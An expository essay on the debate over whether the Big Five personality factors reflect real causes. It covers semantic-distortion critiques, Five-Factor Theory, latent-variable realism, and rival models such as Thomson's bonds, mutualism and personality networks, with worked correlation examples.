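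To test this, Romer and Revelle had eight graduate students read 32 sentences about eight fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students gave each sentence one of eight trait labels, while the other four rated it on all eight traits. Afterwards, everyone rated the men from memory.

| Agreement between the patterns of correlation | Shweder and D'Andrade's seven studies | One label per sentence | Ratings on all eight traits |
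|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and word meaning | .75 | .67 | .63 |
| On-the-spot record and word meaning | .26 | .40 | .71 |
| On-the-spot record and memory | about .25 | .45 | .91 |

Students who used single labels reproduced the supposed distortion, but those who used full ratings did not. The experiment shows that a coding scheme can create the pattern. It is weaker evidence that one did so in the seven studies, because each group had only four judges and the sentences were trait words with a name and a place attached. Each fictional man also had a single, consistent trait, which D'Andrade doubted was true of real people.

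For *Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* (1987), Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf videotaped eight six-person discussion groups. Two judges assigned every activity to exactly one of 16 categories, and two others rated how typical it was of each category. The typicality ratings produced correlations much closer to those from estimates made afterwards than the single-category assignments did. Borkenau and Ostendorf concluded that the evidence supported "systematic overlap" between categories rather than systematic distortion.

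Overlap between categories explains much of what had been blamed on memory, but it gives less support to traits. If one remark counts as both advice and a suggestion, the two categories will correlate even if nobody who gives advice ever makes a separate suggestion. Extraversion is more than a matter of wording only if different acts, such as talking at dinner and seeking out parties, tend to occur in the same people. Neither single labels nor full ratings isolate that relation, because single labels hide the overlap between categories and full ratings include it.

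The kind of word also matters. Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, had 225 students in Mannheim imagine a typical introvert, a typical extravert or an unspecified person, either in everyday life or in a setting such as a pub or a seminar. The students judged how often this person would do ten things, including joking and criticising, and how well six adjectives, including "lively" and "reserved", applied. Correlations among the adjectives closely matched their similarity in meaning (.83 on average), but correlations among the verbs did so only weakly (.24). A general tendency to assume that traits with similar meanings occur together should have affected both. The result is still awkward for the Big Five, because much of the evidence for it came from adjectives. Inventory statements such as "Start conversations" are closer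 to the verbs, while "Am the life of the party" requires interpretation, as an adjective does.

### Agreement about particular people

Two raters can produce the same correlations between traits because they share a vocabulary. But knowing what "extraverted" means cannot lead them to agree that Anna is more extraverted than Ben. Agreement about individuals is therefore better evidence that ratings reflect something about the people rated than agreement about factors is.

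In 1987 McCrae and Costa wrote that one of the strongest arguments for the five-factor model was that the factors appeared in both self-reports and ratings by others. That argument is weak against D'Andrade, because people use the same language to rate themselves and their friends. Stronger evidence came from the 738 ratings they collected of 275 adults by people who knew them. The average rating of a person correlated between .25 and .62 with that person's self-report, depending on the trait and the questionnaire. These correlations would have been near zero if the raters had shared only a language with the people they rated.

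Raters can still agree for bad reasons. Newcomb's raters agreed almost as well about behaviours that at most one of them had seen, such as how a boy made his bed (.64), as about behaviours that many had seen, such as lying around (.71). He concluded that agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since guesses agreed so well. Romer and Revelle answer that the raters may have inferred what they had not seen from what they had, which is sensible if boys are fairly consistent. Newcomb had no records of the unseen behaviour against which to check the ratings. Anna's friends may also agree about her because they have discussed her or have all heard her own account of herself.

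Predicting recorded behaviour avoids that problem. Newcomb's ratings correlated at .41 on average with his counts of the same behaviours, so they carried real information about the boys. Counts from a single occasion are also a hard test, since Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that behaviour looks much more stable when researchers average many samples of it. If people in Anna's group differ in how much they talk, and the amounts on any two days correlate at only .20, averages over two sets of twenty days should correlate at 20 × .20 / (1 + 19 × .20) = .83. The same arithmetic gives a ten-item scale a high alpha.

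Mischel questioned whether different habits go together across situations, but a stable amount of talking is only one habit. Romer and Revelle acknowledge that most observers had watched people in a limited set of situations. Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) point out that even psychologists who define traits by counting everyday acts had relied more often on people's recollections of those acts than on records made at the time.

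### Whether language recorded the pattern

Defenders of the factors can accept D'Andrade's result and explain it differently. If talkative people really do tend to seek company, speakers will often see the two qualities together, start to use words like "outgoing" for both, and come to think of "talkative" and "sociable" as similar in meaning. Judgements of meaning would then reproduce the factors because language reflects how people differ. Much the same question arises about the trait structure that language models later recovered from text.

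The lexical hypothesis does not by itself justify this reply. It can explain why English has a word for talkativeness, but explaining why that word is close in meaning to "sociable" takes a further assumption. In *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987), Borkenau and Ostendorf found some support for the assumption, again with eight videotaped groups of six. People's beliefs about which behaviours go together matched the correlations among recorded acts. But the same people were poor at estimating how likely someone who does one thing is to do another, because they neglected how common each behaviour was. For example, if nearly everyone in a discussion agrees with someone at some point, a quarrelsome member probably does too.

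Some relations between words can be known without observing anyone. "Silent" is the opposite of "talkative" by definition, so a person rated high on one should be rated low on the other. Romer and Revelle take this as a sign that raters are using the scales properly. They compare it to measuring many rectangles and expecting length and width to vary independently because the two concepts are independent. The comparison helps D'Andrade, because length and width are separate concepts, yet the taller books on a shelf are usually wider too, and one has to measure them to find that out.

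The factors depend little on remembering individuals correctly, as one student in Romer and Revelle's experiment shows. This student first rated every sentence on all eight traits. The student's later ratings from memory correlated at only .11 with the first ones, so the student had largely forgotten which man was which, but the correlations between traits matched at .92 across the two sets. The ratings kept a familiar structure, as they had when Passini and Norman's students rated strangers. A researcher who has only that structure cannot tell whether it belongs to the people rated or to the raters.

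## The claim that the factors are causes, 1992 to 2015

By the early 1990s, psychologists had found the five factors in trait words and questionnaires, and in people's ratings of both themselves and others. McCrae and John (1992) reviewed this support in *An Introduction to the Five-Factor Model and Its Applications* and outlined an agenda for explaining where the factors come from and how they operate. That explanation was still missing because the five-factor model is only a claim about which traits go together.

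In 1996, Robert McCrae and Paul Costa proposed the Five-Factor Theory, which holds that the factors are biological properties of a person that help to cause habits and attitudes, and through them behaviour. Other leading researchers on the Big Five did not go that far. Costa and McCrae (2019), in *The Five Factor Theory of Personality*, recall that Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg refused to call their work on trait words a trait theory and did not presume that the words refer to lasting attributes. Robert Hogan thought that trait ratings show how much status and acceptance other people have granted someone. Costa and McCrae found these positions "needlessly modest", given what psychologists had since learned about heredity and the brain.

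### Traits as basic tendencies

Costa and McCrae distinguish basic tendencies, which include the five factors and the narrower traits within them, from characteristic adaptations, the habits, skills, attitudes and relationships that a person develops. Gregariousness, a preference for company, is a basic tendency. A very gregarious person may acquire social skills, many friends and a few club memberships. These adaptations and the situation together lead to particular acts, such as going to a party on Friday. A trait in this sense is not a pattern of behaviour, and nobody can observe it directly, even in themselves. Self-reports are therefore inferences, as friends' ratings are.

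Adaptations depend on a person's surroundings as well as on traits. McCrae and Costa (2008), in *Empirical and Theoretical Status of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, give the example of a woman who smiles at strangers because she was born agreeable and grew up in America, where people do that. In their other example, people low in openness have little need for change, so they come to prefer a familiar world. They discover that they can adopt answers from tradition without much thought, begin to see themselves as conservative and down-to-earth, and choose friends who won't challenge their beliefs. Eventually they habitually settle on the first credible answer to a question.

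The theory's controversial claim is that experience changes the adaptations but not the traits, which change only through biology, mainly as people mature. Costa and McCrae make exceptions for events that alter the biology, such as psychiatric medication or the metal rod that went through Phineas Gage's brain. They also include psychotherapy, because it can cure depression, which they class as a brain disease. That exception makes the theory hard to refute, since any lasting effect of experience presumably involves a change in the brain. If ten years of parties made Ben more extraverted, a defender could reply that the parties had altered his biology.

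Costa and McCrae acknowledge that they cannot yet specify the biological mechanisms. DeYoung (2014) tries to do so in a rival account, Cybernetic Big Five Theory, which treats a person as a system that pursues goals and adapts. In this theory, everyone has the same evolved mechanisms, and traits are differences between people in how those mechanisms are set, much as two thermostats of the same design can differ in how strongly they respond to cold.

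### What the evidence supports

Twin studies provide the main evidence that traits have a biological basis. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' extraversion scores correlate at .50 and fraternal twins' at .25. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the difference of .25 reflects half of the genetic variation, so doubling it gives a heritability of .50. McCrae and Costa report that genes account for about half of the variation in scores on each of the five factors.

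Identical twins have more similar scores than fraternal twins, which would not happen if the scores reflected only a shared vocabulary. The twin results are weaker evidence that extraversion is a single cause. If separate genes influenced how much people talk, how comfortable they feel in company and how often they go out, the sum of the three would be heritable too. Shinji Yamagata and colleagues found in 2006 that genetic influences follow the five-factor pattern, which suggests that traits within a factor share some genes. But those genes might act on one habit, which then encourages the others. Mottus (2020) adds that researchers know of few genes, brain systems or experiences that contribute to one broad factor and not to the rest.

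The scores also last. In 1992 Costa and McCrae estimated that about three-fifths of the variation between people remains stable across adult life. They later raised the figure to perhaps four-fifths, after allowing for measurement error, because studies spanning more than 40 years found that stability stops declining after about 20 years. Average neuroticism, extraversion and openness fall with age, while average agreeableness and conscientiousness rise, but a 30-year-old extravert will probably still be an extravert at 70. This durability doesn't necessarily mean that the scores reflect something inborn. A person's native language is at least as durable, and it comes from their upbringing. Sociable habits might last because each reinforces the others, or because people stay in the same jobs and marriages.

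Five-Factor Theory also led to a testable prediction. If traits depend only on biology, and all humans share a genome, the same factors should appear everywhere. McCrae and Costa's inventory, the NEO-PI-R, uses 240 statements to measure six narrower traits, called facets, within each factor. Researchers have translated it into more than 40 languages, and observers' ratings in 50 cultures produced the five factors. Age groups also differed in much the same ways in China and the United States, although many of the Chinese participants had lived through the Cultural Revolution.

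However, statements with similar meanings still have similar meanings after a good translation. Raters in Peru and Malaysia might therefore link talkativeness with sociability for the reason D'Andrade gave, that the two descriptions overlap. Studies that started from local dictionaries instead of translated statements agreed less well on the number of factors. Costa and McCrae reply that such studies examine the language of personality and only indirectly personality itself. They point out that people whose languages have words only for dark and light aren't colour-blind. Brent Roberts and colleagues proposed a rival explanation for the common age trends, in which societies everywhere encourage adults to become more agreeable and conscientious, and people change accordingly. McCrae and Costa accept that this is possible and call for studies that would test the two theories against each other.

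Finally, the factors predict how people's lives go. Conscientiousness is the most consistent predictor of job performance among the five, and conscientious people tend to live longer. Extraverts tend to have higher lifetime incomes, and people high in neuroticism are more prone to depression. McCrae and Costa concede that traits usually predict any single act poorly, but argue that small influences add up over a lifetime. An instrumentalist can accept all of this, because punctual and hard-working employees do better at work whether or not a deeper conscientiousness causes those habits.

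The psychologist Jack Block warned in 1995 that the Big Five are too broad to predict important outcomes well, as his colleague Ulrich Schimmack recounts on the blog Replication Index. McCrae and Costa acknowledge growing evidence that facets improve on predictions from the five factors alone. If gregariousness mattered only as a sign of extraversion, knowing someone's gregariousness should add nothing to a prediction once their extraversion is known exactly. Five-Factor Theory can accommodate the result, because it treats facets as basic tendencies too, but the result leaves less for the broad factors to explain.

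### From a sum of answers to a cause

All this evidence concerns scores, and a score is a sum of answers. In 2003, Borsboom and colleagues asked what lets psychologists treat that sum as a measure of something else. They distinguished three views of a latent variable such as extraversion. From the formal stance, extraversion is a symbol in an equation. A statistician can work out which correlations would follow if the equation were true, but learns nothing about people by doing so. From the empirical stance, extraversion is an observable number computed from a person's answers, usually as a weighted sum. Psychologists call this number an estimate, and since a symbol can't be estimated, they must mean an estimate of something in the world. The ontological stance concerns what that something is and whether it exists.

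To an operationalist, a trait is nothing more than the sum of a person's item scores, so every set of statements defines its own trait. The IPIP has one extraversion scale with ten statements and another with twenty, and on this view it makes no sense to ask whether both measure the same thing. Yet psychologists routinely ask this, and some tests even give different people different questions and place everyone on one scale.

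Borsboom and colleagues' main argument for realism is that a ranking of people on a trait can be wrong only if there is a right one. Suppose Anna scores 38 on the ten-statement scale and Ben scores 36, the standard deviation of scores is about 8 points, and the scale's alpha of .87 is taken as its reliability. The usual theory of measurement error then gives about a one-in-three chance that Ben is actually the more extraverted of the two. If extraversion were just the sum, there would be no such chance, because Anna's higher score would make her the more extraverted. The same argument applies to the common remark that all statistical models are false, because a model can misdescribe people only if there is a fact about what they are like.

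An instrumentalist might reply that "wrong" only means that a longer test, or the average of many retests, would put Ben ahead. This accounts for the mistake without a hidden trait, but it doesn't explain why the longer test would put Ben ahead. Borsboom and colleagues claim only that realism is the natural reading of these procedures, and they leave opponents to work out another.

Their next argument concerns the direction of the equation. The factor model is reflective, which means that the latent variable determines the answers. In a formative model, the observed variables make up the latent one:

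status = weight × income + weight × education + weight × neighbourhood + remainder

A reflective model requires answers to correlate as their loadings imply, whereas in the other model income and education can make up socioeconomic status even if they are unrelated. Psychologists nearly always choose the reflective model for personality and intelligence. Borsboom and colleagues argue that this choice needs a reason, and that the only good one is a belief that people differ in extraversion before they answer any questions, and answer differently as a result. This belief implies that extraversion exists apart from the answers.

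The argument is about what psychologists commit themselves to, not about whether they are right. A model can fit perfectly when no such variable exists. In the Rasch model, which is common in ability testing, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In the Rasch model, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a one-half chance of answering it correctly. In 1978 R. Wood showed that if people toss coins and a researcher counts heads as correct answers, the results fit the model perfectly, because a fair coin behaves like a question that exactly matches everyone's ability. Some people still get higher totals than others, though nobody is better at tossing heads. A psychologist would notice the problem, since the tosses don't correlate and the totals from a second round would be unrelated to the first.

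Distinct types of people can also produce exactly the same correlations as a continuous factor. Suppose there are two equally common types, one with a value of 1 and the other with a value of −1, and that type influences three answers with loadings of .8, .7 and .6. The values average 0 and their squares average 1, as for a factor in standard units, so the answers again correlate at .56, .48 and .42, even though people of the same type all have the same value. In general, matching the correlations takes one more type than there are factors, so six types can reproduce those of the Big Five. Other features of the data, such as the shape of the distribution of scores, might distinguish the two models, but a factor analysis of the correlations cannot.

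### Components, causes and poor fit

Good fit is therefore not enough to establish a causal theory, but poor fit counts against one. Psychologists can test fit with confirmatory factor analysis (CFA). The researcher decides in advance which statements load on which factor and sets the other loadings to zero. A computer estimates the remaining loadings and compares the correlations they imply with the observed ones. In 1996 McCrae, Costa and three colleagues tested the five-factor model with CFA and found that it fitted poorly. Because principal components analysis had repeatedly produced the same structure, they concluded that the result pointed to "serious problems with CFA itself".

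Denny Borsboom objected in 2006 that McCrae and Costa had confused two kinds of variable. A principal component is formative, meaning that it is calculated from people's answers as a weighted sum. If Anna ticks 5 instead of 4, her score on the component rises, but the score cannot have caused her to tick 5. McCrae and Costa nevertheless described the five dimensions as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. Testing whether such tendencies cause the answers requires at least a reflective model, in which the answers depend on an underlying variable, and they had dismissed the results of that model.

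Borsboom is right that a component cannot cause the answers it consists of. It could still indicate a cause, as a thermometer reading indicates how warm the air is without warming it. If there is a real common factor, a component built from many statements will follow it closely. His objection therefore undermines the inference from five components to five causes, but it gives no reason to think that the causes do not exist.

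In 2012 Borsboom and several colleagues went further, taking the poor fit as a sign that the latent variable hypothesis fails and proposing instead that habits and feelings influence one another in a network. More than a decade after the original charge, Schimmack replied on Replication Index that both sides had misinterpreted the poor fit, which arose because the model let each statement load on only one factor. In his own analysis, "Feel comfortable around others" loads .65 on extraversion and −.23 on neuroticism, while "Stress out easily" loads .69 on neuroticism. If the factors are independent, these loadings imply a correlation of −.23 × .69 = −.16 between the two statements. The strict model sets the −.23 to zero and so implies no correlation, and many small errors of this kind add up to a poor fit.

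Schimmack used a public dataset of answers that 369,151 people gave online to 100 IPIP statements, and built a better model from the Canadian respondents' answers. It included the five factors, a factor for people's tendency to agree with any statement, and another for their tendency to describe themselves favourably. He also added secondary loadings, and links between the unique parts of some statements, wherever they seemed likely, based on the data, to improve the fit. The model's RMSEA, an index of misfit that should be close to 0, was .017. Its CFI, which should be close to 1 and compares the model with one in which the statements are unrelated, was .940. The five factors appeared as intended, though about 15 per cent of the variation in the total scores came from favourable self-description.

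The result removes one argument against the factors, since it was unrealistic to expect every statement to reflect only one trait. It is a weaker argument for them, because Schimmack dropped 20 statements with low loadings on their intended factor and adjusted the model until it fitted the data. Borsboom and his colleagues had criticised this kind of adjustment in 2012. The studies Schimmack cites that combine self-ratings with ratings by others are better evidence, because they find five factors in what different raters agree on, and a person's habit of describing themselves favourably cannot produce that agreement.

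### Latent variables without realism

Some philosophers and psychologists accept reflective models but deny that using them requires realism. Brian Hood argued in 2013 that researchers can test a hypothesis about a latent variable without believing that the variable exists, as long as they think evidence could in principle justify the hypothesis. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, thinks even this requirement is too strong. Researchers need only believe that evidence can justify calling a model empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with the observations. They can then use the model to explain and predict answers while remaining agnostic about whether it is true.

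To support this, Peterson analyses answers from 1,200 people to twelve statements about whether their needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships are satisfied at work. One common rule ignores loadings of .3 or less and keeps all twelve statements in the model. A rule with a lower cut-off, which some researchers recommend for large samples, excludes six of the statements because they reflect more than one need. Both models pass the usual tests of fit, with CFIs of .946 and .998. Peterson treats them as incompatible hypotheses and argues that evidence can justify calling both adequate but not believing both.

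The example damages realism less than it seems to. Both models have the same three factors, and a realist can say that one measures the three needs with twelve statements and the other with six. The models are incompatible only if the choice of statements defines the factor, which a realist denies. The choice between five factors and six types is a better example for Peterson's point, because people cannot differ both only in degree and only in kind.

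Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, consider a related view, on which a factor is just the variation that several answers share. They point out that the shared variation is then part of the answers and so cannot cause them. They see nothing wrong with this view if the aim is only to shorten a long list of variables. A researcher who wants to measure extraversion, however, has to justify ignoring what is unique to each statement and assuming that the answers are unrelated once extraversion is held fixed. A common cause would justify both. That is a good reason to state the causal hypothesis openly, but not to believe it. Van Bork and colleagues note that correlations can count against a common cause but can never verify one.

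Suppose A and C both correlate with B. Researchers can normally test whether B causes both by changing B. If it does, both will change. If instead A causes B and B causes C, only C will change. But when B is a latent variable, such as general intelligence, nobody knows how to change it by itself. Alcohol lowers people's scores on intelligence tests, but it might do so by lowering general intelligence or by impairing memory, attention and reasoning separately, and researchers can't determine which from the scores alone.

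### Einstein's intelligence and his height

Borsboom and colleagues defend the idea that a trait can cause differences between people, but they deny that a factor model of those differences supports any conclusion about causes within one person. Even if extraversion exists and Anna is more sociable than Ben because she has more of it, it does not follow that extraversion made Anna go to Friday's party.

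The remark that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence sounds like a claim about what happened in his head. But psychologists infer general intelligence from how many people differ on tests taken once. In a model of such data, each person has one fixed level of intelligence, so nothing about Einstein can vary with it. The model supports the claim that a less intelligent person would have scored lower than Einstein did, but not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. We can say that Einstein would have failed the test with the intelligence of a fruit fly, but we know this only from comparing people with fruit flies.

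Height is different, because platform shoes would let Einstein reach as high as a taller person. It therefore makes sense to say that Einstein himself could have reached the upper shelves of a library if he had been taller. Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists have not yet established anything similar for intelligence.

They also describe what Einstein might do when a test asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries out some rules in working memory, realises that each number is the sum of the previous two, perhaps recalls the name Fibonacci, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. Different processes can also lead to the same score. Two equally intelligent people may fail a question for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he cannot mentally rotate a shape.

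A cause need not change. Weak brakes can cause a crash even if they have been weak since the car left the factory. We can say this because mechanics know what stronger brakes would have done in that car. But a factor model gives us no such knowledge about Anna, because it was never fitted to changes in her.

To learn whether a factor explains changes within one person, researchers would have to measure that person, say Anna, many times. For a mood, they might find that Anna's good and bad days differ in the same way as cheerful and gloomy people do. For a perfectly stable trait, they should find no structure at all, because her answers would vary only by chance. Costa and McCrae count stability as evidence for their theory, but the more stable a trait is, the less it can explain why Anna was livelier on Friday than on Thursday. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Borkenau and Ostendorf,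 which found that changes within individuals had a substantially different structure from the five-factor structure of differences between people.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a cause cannot operate only between people. He relied on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if setting X to a new value would change Y. Borsboom (2015) reports in *What is causal about individual differences?* that, on Weinberger's argument, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of it, and ultimately in at least one person. If smoking causes cancer in a population, there must be someone whose risk would change if they stopped. Likewise, if differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores, changing John's intelligence ought to change his score.

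Borsboom replies that smoking is a fact about John alone, whereas his position on a latent variable is a fact about John and everyone else. If general intelligence has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, saying that John is at 1 means only that he is above 84 per cent of the population. Lowering his ability would move him to 0, but so would raising the population's average by one standard deviation while his ability stayed the same. Borsboom compares this with the cyclist Vincenzo Nibali, who wore the yellow jersey after the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. Nibali could have lost it without riding any slower if someone else had ridden faster than he did.

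The reply works only if the effect is also relative, as Borsboom acknowledges. If everyone around Ben became more sociable, his rank would fall. His questionnaire score might fall too, because people answer the IPIP by comparing themselves with others. But he would start as many conversations as before, and Five-Factor Theory is supposed to explain that behavior. Borsboom calls the purely between-person reading unsatisfying and says it makes little sense of the search for genes for intelligence or for the neural basis of personality.

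## Rival explanations and genetic tests, 2006 to 2026

In Five-Factor Theory, people's answers to questions about sociability correlate because one biological tendency influences them all. Psychologists had a rival explanation for such correlations decades before the Big Five existed, and have developed several more since 2006. Each rival can reproduce correlations that a single factor also fits, so researchers need other evidence to tell the explanations apart, and much of it now comes from genetics.

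### Thousands of small causes

The oldest rival explanation was about intelligence. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that in a table of correlations between mental tests, each column was roughly a multiple of the next. A single factor would produce this pattern, because the correlation between two tests would then be the product of their loadings on that factor. Spearman concluded that one general ability enters into every test.

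Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, got the same pattern from dice. He let a test score be the total of a set of dice and let some dice count towards more than one test. Two such scores then correlate at

shared dice / √(dice in one test × dice in the other)

Thomson spread 145 dice over ten tests so that no die counted in more than five of them. Two of the tests had 20 and 21 dice with five in common, so they should correlate at 5 / √(20 × 21) = .24. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's index of a general factor, which should be close to 1 if there is one, averaged 1.04 (its correction for sampling error can push it above 1). Thomson estimated that it would take over a thousand boys even to begin to tell his correlations from those of a real general factor.

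Spearman objected that Thomson had prearranged the overlaps. Thomson agreed that they weren't random, but replied that they would have passed Spearman's test anyway. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out the later versions of his model, in which the overlaps arise by chance. Each mental test draws at random on a large stock of small, independent causes, which Thomson called bonds.

Suppose that 10,000 small causes of equal strength bear on how sociable people are. One might be a gene that affects how rewarding company feels, another a happy memory of a birthday party, another a job with many colleagues. "Start conversations" draws on 6,400 of them, "Feel comfortable around people" on 4,900 and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" on 3,600. The first statement draws on 64 per cent of all the causes, so it should also draw on about 64 per cent of the second statement's 4,900,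 which is 3,136. The other two overlaps should be 2,304 and 1,764. Thomson's formula then gives

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = .56

2,304 / √(6,400 × 3,600) = .48

1,764 / √(4,900 × 3,600) = .42

One factor with loadings of .8, .7 and .6 produced exactly these correlations. Here .8 is the square root of .64, the share of the causes that the first statement draws on. With 10,000 causes, a random draw would nearly always put the first correlation within about .01 of .56. A group of statements can also correlate when few causes affect all of them. If ten statements each drew on a random half of the causes, every pair would correlate at about .50, but only about ten causes would affect all ten statements.

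Thomson came to believe that the laws of chance alone produce Spearman's pattern. Tredoux objects that the pattern comes from the assumed shares, which are factor loadings under another name. He also objects that a stock of causes which can each help with any test is already a general ability divided into parts. The first objection is fair, because the laws of chance do not require a statement to draw on 64 per cent of the causes. The second is weaker for personality. A happy memory and a job with many colleagues share only some of their effects, so "extraversion" would be a name for the collection, and Costa and McCrae mean more than that. Thomson also never committed himself to what a bond is, and Tredoux reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought the theory too vague to falsify directly.

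### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that mental abilities correlate because they help one another during development. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading adds to the vocabulary. In their model, which they called mutualism, each ability grows towards a limit, as an animal population does, and the other abilities raise that limit. Once growth has stopped,

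ability = own resources + benefit × sum of the other abilities

Suppose the benefit is .2 and three abilities have resources of their own that are unrelated and vary equally across children. Solving the three equations together shows that each ability is a mixture of four parts of its own resources and one part of each of the others'. In these units, the variance of an ability is 4² + 1² + 1² = 18. The covariance of two abilities, which is the average product of their distances from the mean, is 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9, so their correlation is 9/18 = .50. A factor with a loading of .71 on each ability fits these correlations perfectly, although the equations contain no such factor.

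In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom conclude that general intelligence is then an index with no causal role, and that searching for its basis in genes or the brain is useless. Researchers could still look for the genes that influence each ability's own resources. The van der Maas group also saw difficulties in Thomson's model. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived that model and compared it with mutualism.

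### Personality as a network

*Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium* (Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to personality. Someone who likes people enjoys parties more, so they go to more of them, make friends there, and get more invitations from those friends. On this account, liking people and going to parties correlate because one leads to the other. Extraversion emerges from many such connections, as a flock emerges from birds adjusting to one another, and a stable trait is an equilibrium to which the network tends to return.

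Cramer and colleagues allow for causal, homeostatic and logical connections. A homeostatic connection keeps something within bounds, as when a week of company makes someone want a quiet evening. The logical connections are a weak point, because if part of what we mean by liking parties is liking to be among people, answers to questions about the two will correlate whether or not either attitude affects the other. D'Andrade made the same complaint about trait words.

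The network proposal included a graph of the correlations among answers to single inventory items, meant to show how personality is organised overall. *Fundamental Questions in Personality*, a reply by Wilt, Condon and colleagues, noted that neuroticism items lay close to conscientiousness items in this graph, and extraversion items close to agreeableness items. Factor analyses of the Big Five usually group extraversion with openness, and agreeableness with conscientiousness and emotional stability. Wilt and colleagues thought this difference offered a natural test, though the graph and the factor analyses disagree only about extraversion and agreeableness. Both connect conscientiousness with neuroticism or its opposite, emotional stability. In 2012, however, nobody had a method for testing how well a network fitted.

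Wilt and colleagues agreed that psychologists should not treat a factor as a thing just because an analysis produced it. But they thought Cramer's group had linked genes directly to questionnaire items and left out the nervous system. Genes code for proteins, which affect how biological systems develop and work. A system that responds to reward, for example, could influence many feelings and habits at once. Young children and animals also show regular patterns of behaviour and emotion, which suggests that biology contributes to them. These points support shared biological causes, although several systems could each influence part of what psychologists call extraversion.

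They also doubted that inventory items are good building blocks for a network. "Feel anxious" mostly describes a feeling, but "feel anxious when interacting with other people" also describes a social situation. If a network connects the second item to "avoid parties", part of the connection may come from the wording, since both items refer to social situations.

Schimmack and Gere (2012), in *The Utility of Network Analysis for Personality Psychology*, made the more basic objection that a graph of correlations describes the data but cannot show what causes what. Life satisfaction might have many connections because several traits influence it, or because it influences them. Answers to single questions also contain error, and people's tendency to describe themselves favourably can create connections in the graph between habits that have no effect on each other.

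Both points are right about the 2012 graphs. But Schimmack and Gere recommended structural equation modelling instead, and this family of methods, which includes confirmatory factor analysis, has a similar limitation. Researchers using it must state their causal assumptions, but models with opposite assumptions can fit the same correlations. Schimmack and Gere also preferred to compare neuroticism to the change of season that makes birds flock. Birds respond both to the season and to one another, and personality could likewise involve both a shared cause and direct connections.

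### Behaviour that serves the same purpose

Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012), in *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by*, welcomed a model of personality without causal factors but thought it should include needs and comparators as well as connections of different strengths. A comparator is a process that compares how things are with how a person wants them to be, much as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting.

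Suppose Anna has a strong need for company and Ben a weak one. Anna phones her friends more often than Ben does and also goes to more parties, so the two habits correlate positively across people. On any one evening, though, a long phone call may satisfy Anna's need and make her less likely to go out, in which case the two correlate negatively within Anna. A network drawn from a single questionnaire would then give the wrong sign for the relation between her calls and her parties.

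Dustin Wood and his colleagues Gardner and Harms developed this into a general account in *How Functionalist and Process Approaches to Behavior Can Explain Trait Covariation* (2015). People tend to do what they expect to bring results they value. Different acts can therefore be correlated because they serve the same goal or depend on the same expectation or ability. Someone who expects strangers to be friendly has a reason to start conversations, accept invitations and ask for help. Wanting to be in charge is also a reason to start conversations, but perhaps not to ask for help.

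A goal or expectation of this kind is a common cause only of the acts it gives a reason for. If many goals and expectations each caused a different set of acts, those sets would overlap much as Thomson's dice did, and a factor analysis could still find one broad factor. But the account explains little if researchers infer the goal from the acts. To claim that Anna goes to parties because she values company, they need separate evidence that she values it, such as what she gives up for it or whether she stops going when the parties no longer provide it.

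### Models that fit equally well

Network researchers now usually draw a connection only if two answers still correlate after they statistically hold all the other answers constant. This is a partial correlation. For the first two sociable statements, with the third held constant, it is

(.56 − .48 × .42) / √((1 − .48²) × (1 − .42²)) = .45

The other two partial correlations are .33 and .21. A network with these three connections implies correlations of exactly .56, .48 and .42. One factor, 10,000 small causes and three direct connections therefore fit the same data perfectly.

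Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three Representations of the Ising Model*, proved a stronger result for yes-or-no answers. A network of mutual influences can give every possible pattern of answers the same probability as a model with a common cause. A third model, in which the answers jointly produce a common effect and the researcher sees only people selected by that effect, can also give the same probabilities. Even with enough data of this kind to estimate every probability perfectly, a researcher could not tell from the data which mechanism produced the answers.

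Riet van Bork and colleagues replied in *Latent Variable Models and Networks* that equivalent models need not be equally plausible. Suppose liking people affects how many friends someone has only through party-going. If liking people correlates with party-going at .56, and party-going with number of friends at .42, then liking people and number of friends should correlate at .56 × .42 = .24, and their partial correlation controlling for party-going should be zero. A one-factor model would fit these correlations only if party-going had a loading of 1, which would make the supposed hidden trait identical to party-going.

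If a single factor underlies all the items, no item measures it perfectly, and all loadings are positive, then every partial correlation is positive and smaller than the ordinary correlation, as .45 is smaller than .56. In a sparse network, many pairs of items are unconnected, and their partial correlations are zero. Van Bork and colleagues proposed a test that compares how well these two patterns fit the data. It can distinguish a sparse network from a single factor, but it can't help if nearly everything in the network affects everything else, or if there are several factors and the items load on more than one.

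An experiment such as Ben's course in starting conversations could do better. But if he also became more comfortable in company, the course might simply have made him more confident in general. Researchers could therefore compare courses with different aims, such as starting conversations and feeling at ease. In the mutualism example above, extra resources for one ability raise it four times as much as they raise each of the other two. If mutualism also holds here, each course would mainly improve what it taught, with a smaller effect on the other. If both courses worked by changing a single common cause, they would produce the same pattern of changes.

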